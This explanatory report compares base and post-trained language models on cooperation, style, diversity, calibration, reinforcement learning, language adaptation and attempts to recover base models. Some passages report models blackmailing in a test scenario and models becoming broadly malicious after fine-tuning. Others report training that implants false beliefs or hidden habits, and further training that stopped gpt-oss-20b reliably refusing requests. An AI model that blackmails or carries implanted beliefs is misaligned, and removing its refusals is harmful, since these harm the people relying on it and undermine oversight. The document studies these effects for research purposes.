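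A possible explanation is that post-trained models are quicker to stop cooperating after a partner fails to cooperate, and slower to start again. The partner is a copy with the same habits, so each refusal would provoke another. In Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade, a later stage of reinforcement learning on following instructions partly restored cooperation, although the model still cooperated less when it could see more history.

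It is less clear that the base models are cooperative. In a game about paying to help others, they paid in 53% to 54% of cases whether helping was very worthwhile or barely so, which is similar to what a model choosing almost at random would do. The SFT models paid in 13% to 16% of cases. But in another game, where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, the base models' rate of volunteering fell from 81% to 70% as the cost rose, so they did respond to incentives. Post-training may therefore have replaced a mixture of cooperation and noise with a more consistent strategy.

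### Writing and behaving like people

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) measures how far post-training moves a model from human writing. The researchers gave models the first 500 words of British texts in many genres and compared their continuations with the real ones. They scored each text on six dimensions of style, such as how narrative it is. Linguists had derived these dimensions from 67 features of grammar and vocabulary. Human writers also change style partway through a text, so the benchmark divides a model's average shift on each dimension by a measure of the variation between the two halves of the human texts.

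The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human style overall. Its average shift from human style was about as large as the difference between the two halves of the human texts. The instruction-tuned version failed completely on some texts.

OpenAI's older davinci-002 also did well, especially at leaving references dependent on context, where most models become too explicit. Milička and colleagues included it because it predates the practice of training on text from earlier language models. They compare it to "pre-nuclear steel", made before atomic tests contaminated new production. It is a useful standard for clean text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of post-training because the study has no post-trained version of the same model. The Llama pair does, except that the instruction-tuned model needed a system prompt telling it to continue the text, because chat models tended to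 summarise or answer it instead.

System prompts can have a large effect on style. GPT-3.5 wrote more like newer OpenAI models with ChatGPT's long system prompt than with a short one. Comparing with a base model also requires one that is capable in the language being studied. Neither davinci-002 nor Llama produced usable Czech text, and the researchers conclude that no truly functional base model exists for Czech.

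*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares human, base and post-trained continuations of the same opening, holding subject, model family and length constant. It finds that post-training makes a model's output less like human text.

The same is true of predicting what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. In one, a participant decides whether strings of letters are English words and wrongly rejects "seaplane". The researchers measured the probability each model gave to people's actual responses, including mistakes. This method suits base models because they only have to continue a transcript.

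In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small, but they grew with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models improved. Post-training can also make a model more human-like, though. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on some of these experiments, predicted people better than it had before fine-tuning, even in new tasks.

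Comparing with a base model can also show that post-training did not cause a weakness. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models know US population statistics, such as how many 16-year-olds have used marijuana. The best open-weight model scored only 41 out of 100 on the simpler tasks. Instruction tuning helped some models and hurt others but made no substantial difference, so the poor results seem to come from pretraining. However, models with scores this low had little knowledge that tuning could have removed.

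Comparing with the base model can show that both pretraining and post-training shaped a behaviour. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, tested whether models adapt to a user's variety of English. They scored adaptation from 0 (none) to 1 (the replies differ as much as the requests do). For British spelling, OLMo 2 7B's score fell from 0.17 in the base model to 0.12 after SFT and 0.06 after DPO. For African American English, it fell from 0.02 in the base model to almost zero after SFT. The base model already matched prestigious varieties more than stigmatised ones, and post-training reduced its adaptation to both. Someone who tested only the finished model might wrongly conclude that post-training had taught it to favour British users.

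DPO still seems to have added some favouritism. Kou and colleagues measured how much DPO changed the probability of a matching reply relative to a standard one, which requires checkpoints from before and after DPO. In all ten model families they studied, the change favoured matching British or Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish. However, they chose this test after registering their plans, and the registered version gave a clear result in only two families.

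### Where variety disappears

Post-trained models tend to give similar answers when asked the same thing repeatedly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* traces this loss of variety through 13 versions of OLMo 3 7B. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the final Think model kept 38% of the base model's variety, and the final Instruct model kept 34%. The RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO, kept 93%.

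The two assistants lost their variety at different stages. Think lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT, where its examples came from only two teacher models, and hardly any at DPO. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, so training on examples from more sources restored some of the variety, leaving Instruct 38% below the base. Instruct then lost another 23% at DPO. Turning off the Think model's reasoning did not bring variety back, which suggests that the loss is in the weights.

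Some of this loss is useful, because wrong answers add variety too. Only 38% of the lost variety was among correct answers on a set of short programming problems, compared with 83% on a test of following precise instructions. When asked for stories, the base model wrote the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones in 16 attempts, and the assistants about 2.6. Yet a judge model preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The assistants are therefore the better choice for a user who wants one story, but may not be for a user who wants many different ones.

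### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier findings that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration even when accuracy improves.

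The losses used in training help explain this. In pretraining and SFT, the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If answer A is right in 70% of similar cases, the model does best by giving it 70%. Preference optimisation does not have this property. Suppose a judge gives A one point more than B, and β is 0.5. The exact solution for preference optimisation multiplies A's probability relative to B's by e² ≈ 7.4, which raises it from 70% to about 95% even though the model has learned nothing about the question.

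Results from real checkpoints fit this explanation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared Mistral 7B with two versions of Zephyr, a model built on it. The base model and the SFT version were fairly well calibrated, while the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. However, base models were systematically underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems.

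It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from the weights and how much from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in that format. Post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, so the format does matter. A fair comparison therefore has to test the post-trained model with and without its chat template.

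Some researchers use the base model to correct the assistant's confidence. They divide the scores behind the assistant's probabilities by a number called the temperature, choosing the value that brings those probabilities closest to the base model's. A temperature above 1 makes the assistant less confident. *SupportCal* (2026) refines this method by giving less weight to questions on which the two models disagree. It requires the assistant's own base model but not the correct answers to the questions.

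Using a base model's confidence to repair a post-trained model's calibration doesn't always work. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested five Qwen3 models and found that the base model's confidence was a worse guide to whether an answer was correct than self-consistency, the share of repeated answers that agree. A base model that judges its own answers well may be worse at judging another model's. Developers can therefore improve calibration without a base model, but they still need one to show that post-training caused the poor calibration.

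### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers also need the base model to find out whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it solve familiar ones more often. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Imagine a test with two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The average pass@k is then:

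| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it with ten because it still occasionally solves the second problem.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In several model families, the trained models did better when allowed few attempts at each problem, and the base models did better when allowed many. The researchers also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models use existing abilities more often, whereas distillation could add new ones from a teacher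 model.

On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the OLMo 3 base model solved 56% of the problems in one attempt and the Think model solved 93%. With 16 attempts, every version solved 94% to 97%, so on this test post-training mainly made the model more reliable. Because every version scored so highly with 16 attempts, the test can't show whether post-training helps with harder problems.

A high pass@k can also come from luck. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 1 to 100, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, which gives a pass@256 of about 92%. Researchers therefore have to check the reasoning as well as the answer before crediting a base model with an ability. Even a real ability has little practical use if it appears once in a thousand attempts and nobody can tell which attempt is right.

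*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base. A curriculum, which puts easier problems before harder ones, could plausibly do this. If a model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, ordinary training will almost never produce a success to reward. Practice on easier problems might raise the rate to one in fifty, and training on the hard problem could then begin to work. The original base model would still almost certainly fail if given a thousand attempts. Whether this counts as a new ability or a rare one made common depends on how many attempts the base model gets, and on which base model researchers use, since mid-training can greatly change what reinforcement learning achieves.

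### The same few model families

Researchers can make these comparisons only on models whose developers published the necessary checkpoints. Here is what the studies used:

| Study | Subject | Models with a base or earlier stage | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naboulsi | Citations | Llama 3.1 with Tülu 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 | 72B |
| Liu and colleagues | Cooperation | Seven families, including OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 | 8B |
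| Kou and colleagues | Dialect, stage by stage | OLMo 2 and 3, Tülu 2 and 3, Zephyr | 32B |
| *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* | Variety | OLMo 3 | 7B |
| Binz and colleagues | Human behaviour | Mainly Qwen, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 | 72B |
| Milička and colleagues | Style | Llama 3.1 | 405B |

The Allen Institute produced nine of the ten model families in Kou and colleagues' stage-by-stage comparison, so ten similar results are weaker evidence than they would be from ten unrelated developers. If the institute's training data has an unusual effect, as the preference pairs behind OLMo 3's sycophancy did, several studies could mistake it for a general effect of DPO. Access to the base models of the three Tülu families was also restricted, so Kou and colleagues started from the SFT versions.

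Missing base models also limit which questions researchers can answer. For the Assistant Axis study, Lu and colleagues had a base for Gemma 2 27B and a substitute for Llama 3.3 70B, but neither for Qwen 3 32B, the model that most readily claimed to be human when they steered it away from the Assistant. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it learned this tendency in pretraining or post-training. In Binz and colleagues' study, the base of Qwen2.5 72B, from 2024, predicted human behaviour best. Newer Qwen bases predict people better than older ones of similar size, but Qwen hasn't published one that large in its latest generations.

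We don't know how well results from these models apply to the most capable ones. The citation results are encouraging, since the 8B and 70B Llama models changed in much the same way. But size can matter a lot, as it did for models' recognition of their own text. Newer post-training is also more extensive, and the widening gap in Qwen suggests that studies of older models may underestimate its effects. More training could also remove some problems. Naboulsi's models almost never admitted that they didn't know a source, while another team got recent frontier models to abstain in 27% of cases on science problems by changing the prompt. Naboulsi makes no claim about closed frontier models.

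Researchers could test larger models than they have so far. DeepSeek has published the base and post-trained versions of its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro, but none of the studies in the table used them. Running them is expensive, and the pair doesn't include the intermediate checkpoints needed to separate the effects of SFT from those of later stages.

### When the finished model is enough

Most people never use a base model, and much safety research doesn't need one. If an assistant invents citations in three quarters of its answers when asked for sources, a law firm should not rely on it for sources, whatever the cause. Lu and colleagues needed only post-trained models to study how assistants drift out of character. They found that the further a model was from the Assistant character in its first answer, the more likely it was to comply with a harmful request in its second (correlations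 of 0.39 to 0.52). Developers can treat this drift as a warning sign and limit it without knowing which stage of training produced it.

Researchers can also study causes in finished models by changing one thing at a time. Naboulsi changed the prompt, and Maiya and colleagues trained new characters into existing assistants. Such experiments can give stronger evidence than a comparison with a base model, because the researcher controls exactly what changes. But they show the effects of the new prompt or training rather than those of the developer's original post-training.

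A base model can also be a poor standard of comparison. If it fails to follow an instruction or misreads a game, a researcher may mistake the error for restraint or generosity. Measuring probabilities, as Binz and colleagues did, reduces this problem because the model doesn't have to follow instructions.

Comparing with a base model matters most when someone wants to fix a problem at its source. In the models Naboulsi tested, most of the rise in invented citations happened during SFT, so changing only the preference data would probably leave much of it in place. A company can run this kind of test on its own unpublished checkpoints, but outsiders can't repeat it and have to trust the company's explanation.

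## Can a post-trained model be adapted without its persona, or turned back into a base model?

Developers who want to train a model further can also use its base. A university that wants a Wolof model, for example, could train a public base on Wolof text and then choose its own post-training. If only the assistant is public, the university has to build on the character its developer gave it and hope that the useful parts survive further training.

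Starting from the base model gives developers the most control over the finished character, but they have to supply all the post-training. Starting from the assistant saves that work but risks damaging skills that the original company trained at great expense. Some developers try to get both advantages by training the base on the new material, then adding the published post-training back through arithmetic on the weights.

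### Adding post-training back

Let B stand for the base model's weights, P for the post-trained model's weights, and Δ for the change that results from training the base on new material. Then

(B + Δ) + (P − B) = P + Δ

Chat Vector adds the difference between the assistant and its original base to the newly trained base. Shadow-FT adds the change the base learned in that training to the assistant. Both methods give the same weights. If a weight is 0.50 in the base and 0.53 in the assistant, and training on Wolof moves the base's copy to 0.46, Chat Vector computes 0.46 + 0.03 and Shadow-FT computes 0.53 − 0.04, which both equal 0.49.

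B cancels out of the sum, but the developer still needs the base, because Δ comes from training it. Training the assistant on the same Wolof text would generally produce a different change, and adding that change to the assistant is ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who has only the 0.53 also can't tell how much of it came from post-training.

The arithmetic assumes that the two changes don't interfere with each other. This is plausible because a base model and the assistant made from it have very similar weights, as *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) notes, but only experiments can show how well the arithmetic works.

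Subtraction also can't isolate changes made before the earliest published checkpoint. *One Offset, Many Models* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) calculated weight differences for 31 models that 26 groups had fine-tuned for classification. Thirteen of these started from Qwen3.5-4B, which by Qwen's naming is already post-trained. The differences for those models include the changes from the groups' fine-tuning but not the changes Qwen made to turn its base model into an assistant.

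### New skills and facts

Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) compared these routes in *GIFT*, training on 2,000 worked mathematics solutions and 10,000 medical exam questions. Their method, GIFT, also trains the base and transfers the change, but it multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the assistant assigns to that token. The base therefore learns mostly from wording that the assistant was already likely to produce. The table gives average test scores.

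| Assistant and subject | Untouched | Trained directly | Change learned on the base | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 16.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 41.3 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, mathematics | 16.8 | 12.2 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 62.6 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 68.8 |

Direct training on a subject made every assistant worse at it. The losses are surprisingly large for such small datasets, and gentler training might have done less harm. Ruan and colleagues used the same settings for every method. They also sampled the mathematics answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token, and they say this sampling amplifies the damage. Using the base model didn't guarantee an improvement, since plain transfer lowered the score of Qwen2.5, the strongest of these assistants at mathematics.

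Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, used the same arithmetic, which they call grafting, to change a model's beliefs. They wrote documents that presented false claims as true, then trained either Qwen3-14B's base model (for grafting) or its assistant (for direct training) on them. Direct training produced stronger belief in the claims (93 out of 100, compared with 82 for grafting), but it lowered the assistant's average score on ability tests from 79 to 64, while grafting lowered it only to 78. When they stopped direct training early, with belief about as strong as with grafting, the ability score was still only 66.

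Direct training also made the model worse at telling fact from fiction. A related experiment taught Qwen hidden habits through documents about invented companies. The directly trained model then gave Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, compared with 18% after grafting and 3% before this training.

The best evidence that the base itself matters comes from OLMo 3 32B, because Nutter and colleagues could train the checkpoint from each stage and apply each resulting change to the final Instruct model. They measured how decisively the model preferred one option to another, on a scale from 0 to 100. The untouched Instruct model scored 61, compared with 63 when given the change learned on the base checkpoint and between 32 and 44 when given changes learned on the SFT, DPO or final checkpoints. An SFT checkpoint is therefore a poor substitute for the base.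 However, grafting taught the intended habit less strongly than direct training did (42 out of 100, compared with 57).

The method also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Decisiveness fell from 68 to 57 with direct training and to 63 with grafting, though this was a single training run.

### A new character

Transferring a character from the base seems harder than transferring facts. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on conversations containing bad medical or financial advice, which is known to make assistants broadly malicious. When they trained the assistant directly, it gave misaligned answers to 15% to 17% of unrelated questions. When they trained the base on the same conversations and transferred the change to the assistant, the rate was close to zero. It reached 12% to 16% only when they multiplied the change by 2.5 or 3.

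So the existing Assistant can largely mask a character learned on the base model. This helps a developer who wants to add knowledge without changing the model's temperament, but it is less useful to one who wants to replace the Assistant.

Documents about values transferred better. Nutter and colleagues used versions of Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron Super that other researchers had mid-trained with or without documents based on a constitution. In a test that tempts a model to blackmail someone, the fully post-trained model without the documents did so in 45% of cases, and the one mid-trained on them did so in 32.5%. Adding the change made by the documents after post-training instead lowered the rate to 0.2%, probably because post-training could not then weaken the effect. This suggests that a developer with access to the base model can correct the Assistant's conduct this way. Maiya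 and colleagues' character training, which replaced the default persona outright, worked directly on assistants and didn't need a base model.

### A new language

When adapting a model to another language, the assistant can be a better starting point than the base model, even when both are available. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, built 17 Basque versions of Llama 3.1 8B from different starting points and training data. They tested them on benchmarks and asked 1,680 volunteers to compare their answers. Versions built from Meta's assistant consistently did better than those built from the base model. The best raised the average Basque benchmark score from 51 to 62.

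The likely reason is that the models that started from the base had to learn to follow instructions from synthetic examples sampled from Meta's assistant, a weak substitute for Meta's own post-training. A company with a better post-training recipe might get a different result. The models that started from the assistant also lost some ability in English and Spanish, while those that started from the English base improved in all three languages, though from a lower level.

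Some of the Assistant's caution survived. A version built on the assistant answered 24% of unsafe Basque requests unsafely, compared with 44% for a version built on the base with the same training. Meta's unmodified assistant did so for only 8%, partly because its comprehension of Basque was so poor that its answers were incoherent. All three figures are multiples of 4%, so the test may have included as few as 25 unsafe requests.

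Training a post-trained model on plain text can damage the Assistant's usefulness far more than its caution. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo 2 Instruct on plain text in five languages, including Igbo and Nepali. When they trained all the weights of the 7B model, its English chat and instruction-following scores fell by 34% on average, but its safety score fell by only about 6%. They then froze the half of the model that was most active on 500 sample conversations. With this method, the chat and instruction-following scores fell by only 6%, and the safety score hardly changed.

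*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives scores from 0 to 1.

| Skill | Original assistant | After Wolof SFT | After Wolof pretraining and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Wolof | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Understanding English | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Following instructions | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Calling software functions | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
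| Safety | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

The extra pretraining on raw text brought almost no further gain in Wolof and made most other skills worse. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) found that base models can lose skills too. After training on a new language, they usually became worse at Copain, a test of learning from examples in the prompt. Mixing English into the training data raised scores substantially, by around 20 points for Llama 2 in Basque.

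*Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) points out that Chat Vector's weight arithmetic can't be used on families such as Phi-4 and EXAONE-3.5, whose developers published only assistants. The paper's alternative, ElChat, trains the assistant directly on the new language, then blends the resulting weights with the original assistant's. It also copies back the original weights for the special tokens in the chat template.

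Across seven languages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.58 on English school mathematics with ElChat and 0.33 with Chat Vector. It also followed instructions better with ElChat (0.47 against 0.38), while Chat Vector did slightly better on a test of open conversation. Leaving out the copied tokens lowered ElChat's mathematics score to 0.37, so the chat template's tokens seem important for bringing out the Assistant's skills. Both methods added 10,000 tokens to the vocabulary, and such a large change to the base may be harder to combine with the old post-training than the small changes Ruan and Nutter tested.

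Developers sometimes have to start from a post-trained model because its base was never released. Swallow LLM (2026), a Japanese research project, trained one model from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base but another from the post-trained Qwen3-32B, whose base Qwen never released. The project also adapted OpenAI's gpt-oss models, putting the smaller one through 419 billion tokens of continued pretraining, followed by SFT and reinforcement learning. Even after this training, Swallow LLM's *GPT OSS Swallow 20B RL v0.1* page warns that the model may not identify itself consistently, and quotes a line telling the model that it is ChatGPT. Swallow LLM (2026) reports that the 120B version's score rose by 15 points on a mathematics competition but fell by 8.6 on graduate-level science questions, and that the project hasn't yet found the cause.

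### Composer 2

Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, built a leading product without starting from a published base model. Its Composer 2 model, released in March 2026, started from Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot published only in post-trained form. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company chose K2.5 after testing candidates' coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently they ran.

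Cursor first continued pretraining on a large dataset, mostly of code, then extended the model's context length and added a short round of SFT. It then trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Some rewards concerned the model's manner, including its communication and coding style. Cursor also watched for new habits during training and added rewards to correct them, for instance when the model began leaving long trains of thought in code comments.

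Most of the compute spent on the final model was Cursor's own. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a post by Lee Robinson of Cursor, who wrote that only about a quarter came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes this as a quarter of the pretraining, while Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open* (2026) describes it as a quarter of the training compute, which is closer to Robinson's post.

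In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi checkpoint. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of that model's compute at 85%. If both figures are calculated the same way, Cursor's own training compute grew from three times Moonshot's to almost six times.

Cursor calls K2.5 a base model, meaning the model it started from. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes that starting point as an open-source checkpoint, which suggests it was the published, post-trained model. Moonshot may instead have privately supplied an earlier checkpoint, since Willison (2026) quotes a Moonshot statement that Cursor used K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership.

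The original assistant doesn't seem to have held Composer 2 back. Composer 2 scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of software repair, and Cursor considered that score comparable to those of the best systems at the time. Reinforcement learning raised both its average score and its best score over several attempts, so the training did more than make the model produce its existing solutions more often.

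It's unclear how much of Kimi's persona survived in Composer 2, because Cursor hasn't published a comparison of the two models' manner. Cursor didn't introduce Composer 2 as a Kimi model. According to Heavybit, the connection became known when a developer noticed "kimi-k2p5" in a model identifier, but that was a label in Cursor's software and isn't evidence of the model's character. Cursor also wanted a helpful assistant for programmers, so it would have welcomed any of Kimi's helpfulness that remained. A novelist or researcher who wants a model with no assistant persona would need to remove that helpfulness, and few of them could pay for several times the compute that went into K2.5.

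### Running the reward formula backwards

If post-training only reweights the replies of an earlier model, one might hope to undo it by calculation. Rearranging the exact solution for preference optimisation gives the reference model's probabilities:

π₀(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp(−r(x, y) / β)

Anyone with the weights can calculate π, the published model's probability of a reply, but they don't know the reward r, and the formula is very sensitive to it. If β is 0.1 and the estimated difference in reward between two replies is off by 0.1, the calculated odds between those replies are off by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

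In the earlier example, preference optimisation raised the probability of an assistant-style reply from 2% to 99.8%. With the true reward of 1, the reversed formula recovers the original 2%. An estimated reward of 0.9 gives 5% instead, and 0.5 gives 75%. The published model's probabilities are the same in each case, so nobody can tell from them which estimate is right.

DPO makes the problem circular, because the reward it implies is

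r(x, y) = β · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that is the same for every reply to x

Calculating this reward requires π₀, the model one is trying to recover. Even a perfect calculation would usually recover only the model as it was after SFT, and SFT has no similar formula to reverse. Real training also departs from the ideal solution. Steering the model away from the Assistant doesn't solve the problem either, since it can make the model play another character.

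### The gpt-oss-20b experiment

One can also try to imitate the base model through further training, without calculating its original weights. In August 2025, less than two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, published gpt-oss-20b-base, which he made with a small amount of further training on ordinary web documents. He reasoned that most of the pretrained knowledge must still be in the weights, so a small change might be enough to make the model continue text again (VentureBeat, 2025).

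Morris said the work had "basically reversed the alignment part of LLM training". The new model continued text without reasoning first, wrote more varied passages and no longer reliably refused requests. It also reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried, which shows some memorised text was still accessible.

After criticism, Morris explained that the project had not recovered the original base model's weights. He claimed that it had recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", meaning that the two models gave outputs similar probabilities even if their weights differed. This is a reasonable aim, since many uses of a base model depend only on its outputs. But OpenAI has never published the base model, so outsiders can't measure the error.

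Critics objected that the model still had its assistant persona. According to Morris, it sometimes acted like a polite chatbot when a prompt had lines labelled for a human and an assistant. It could also still reason through problems in the original chat template, though less well. The new training may have stopped the model from treating every text as a conversation without removing what it had learned about the Assistant.

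The chatbot behaviour alone doesn't prove this, because real base models also act as an assistant when the prompt is laid out as a chat. The model's retained skill in the chat template is better evidence, since it learned that format and its style of reasoning in post-training.

Some early users suspected that OpenAI had trained gpt-oss heavily on synthetic text. If so, the original base model might have sounded much like an assistant, and Morris's model, which writes like an ordinary web page, would be a poor copy of it. Morris's model could still be useful for writing natural prose, but it could mislead anyone who wanted to know what OpenAI's post-training had changed.

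### Rare continuations

A model can write in a base model's style without producing the same range of text. Much of a base model's value lies in continuations that appear once in a hundred or once in ten thousand attempts, and a reader can't tell from a few samples whether these are missing.

Suppose at some point in a story, the real base model gives a total probability of 1% to a large set of unusual continuations, while the imitation gives them 0.1%. In twenty samples, both models will probably produce only common continuations. In 10,000 samples, the base model will produce about 100 unusual ones and the imitation about ten. If the models agreed on everything else, the KL divergence would be only about 0.014, so an average score could easily hide this difference.

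Post-training makes such a loss likely, since it removed most of the base model's variety from the OLMo 3 assistants. Further training on ordinary documents should bring back common patterns first, because those documents contain more examples of them. A rare continuation might return only if the training text included something similar, or if the model's old knowledge of it became accessible again along with the general style.

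The same objection applies to prompts that get an assistant to write like a base model. The result may be the Assistant's imitation of a base model, with rougher prose but the same narrow range of choices. One simple check is to ask for a thousand surnames or random numbers and see whether a few answers dominate.

### A fair test of recovery

A fair test would apply the recovery method to an assistant whose base model is public, without using that base, and then compare the recovered model with it. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of five suitable families, Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, using models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. With OLMo and Apertus, a researcher could also use the intermediate checkpoints to see whether a method recovers the base or only the model after SFT. Morris told VentureBeat that the next step would be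 to try the method on instruct models such as Qwen's.

The researcher would give every model the same passages, none of them used for the recovery, and record the probabilities for the next token at each position. If D(base, M) is the average KL divergence of a model M from the real base, then

share recovered = 1 − D(base, recovered model) / D(base, assistant)

A result of 1 would mean that the recovered model predicts exactly as the base model does, and 0 would mean that it is no closer to the base model than the assistant was. A negative result would mean that the method had moved it further away.

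The passages should include web pages, fiction, code and dialogues, because a method trained on web pages might do well on those and poorly on the rest. The researcher should also report results separately for tokens to which the real base model assigns low probability, since the average mostly reflects common ones. Long samples from each model would show whether small errors build up.

The test also needs a control, because recovery by further training both weakens the Assistant and teaches the model the new text. Giving the real base the same training would show how large the second effect is. If that training moved the base far from its starting point, the method would be producing a general imitation of web text rather than recovering a particular base.

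Nutter and colleagues found that a change learned on OLMo 3's base did much less damage than one learned on any later checkpoint. Developers could also test a recovered base by learning the same change on it, adding that change to the Instruct model and measuring the damage. If the recovered base worked as well as the real one, it would be a usable substitute even if some of its probabilities were wrong.

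Success on a small OLMo model would be only moderate evidence about gpt-oss or Kimi K3, whose developers may have used far more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek V4, whose base and assistant versions are both public, would be a harder and more relevant test.
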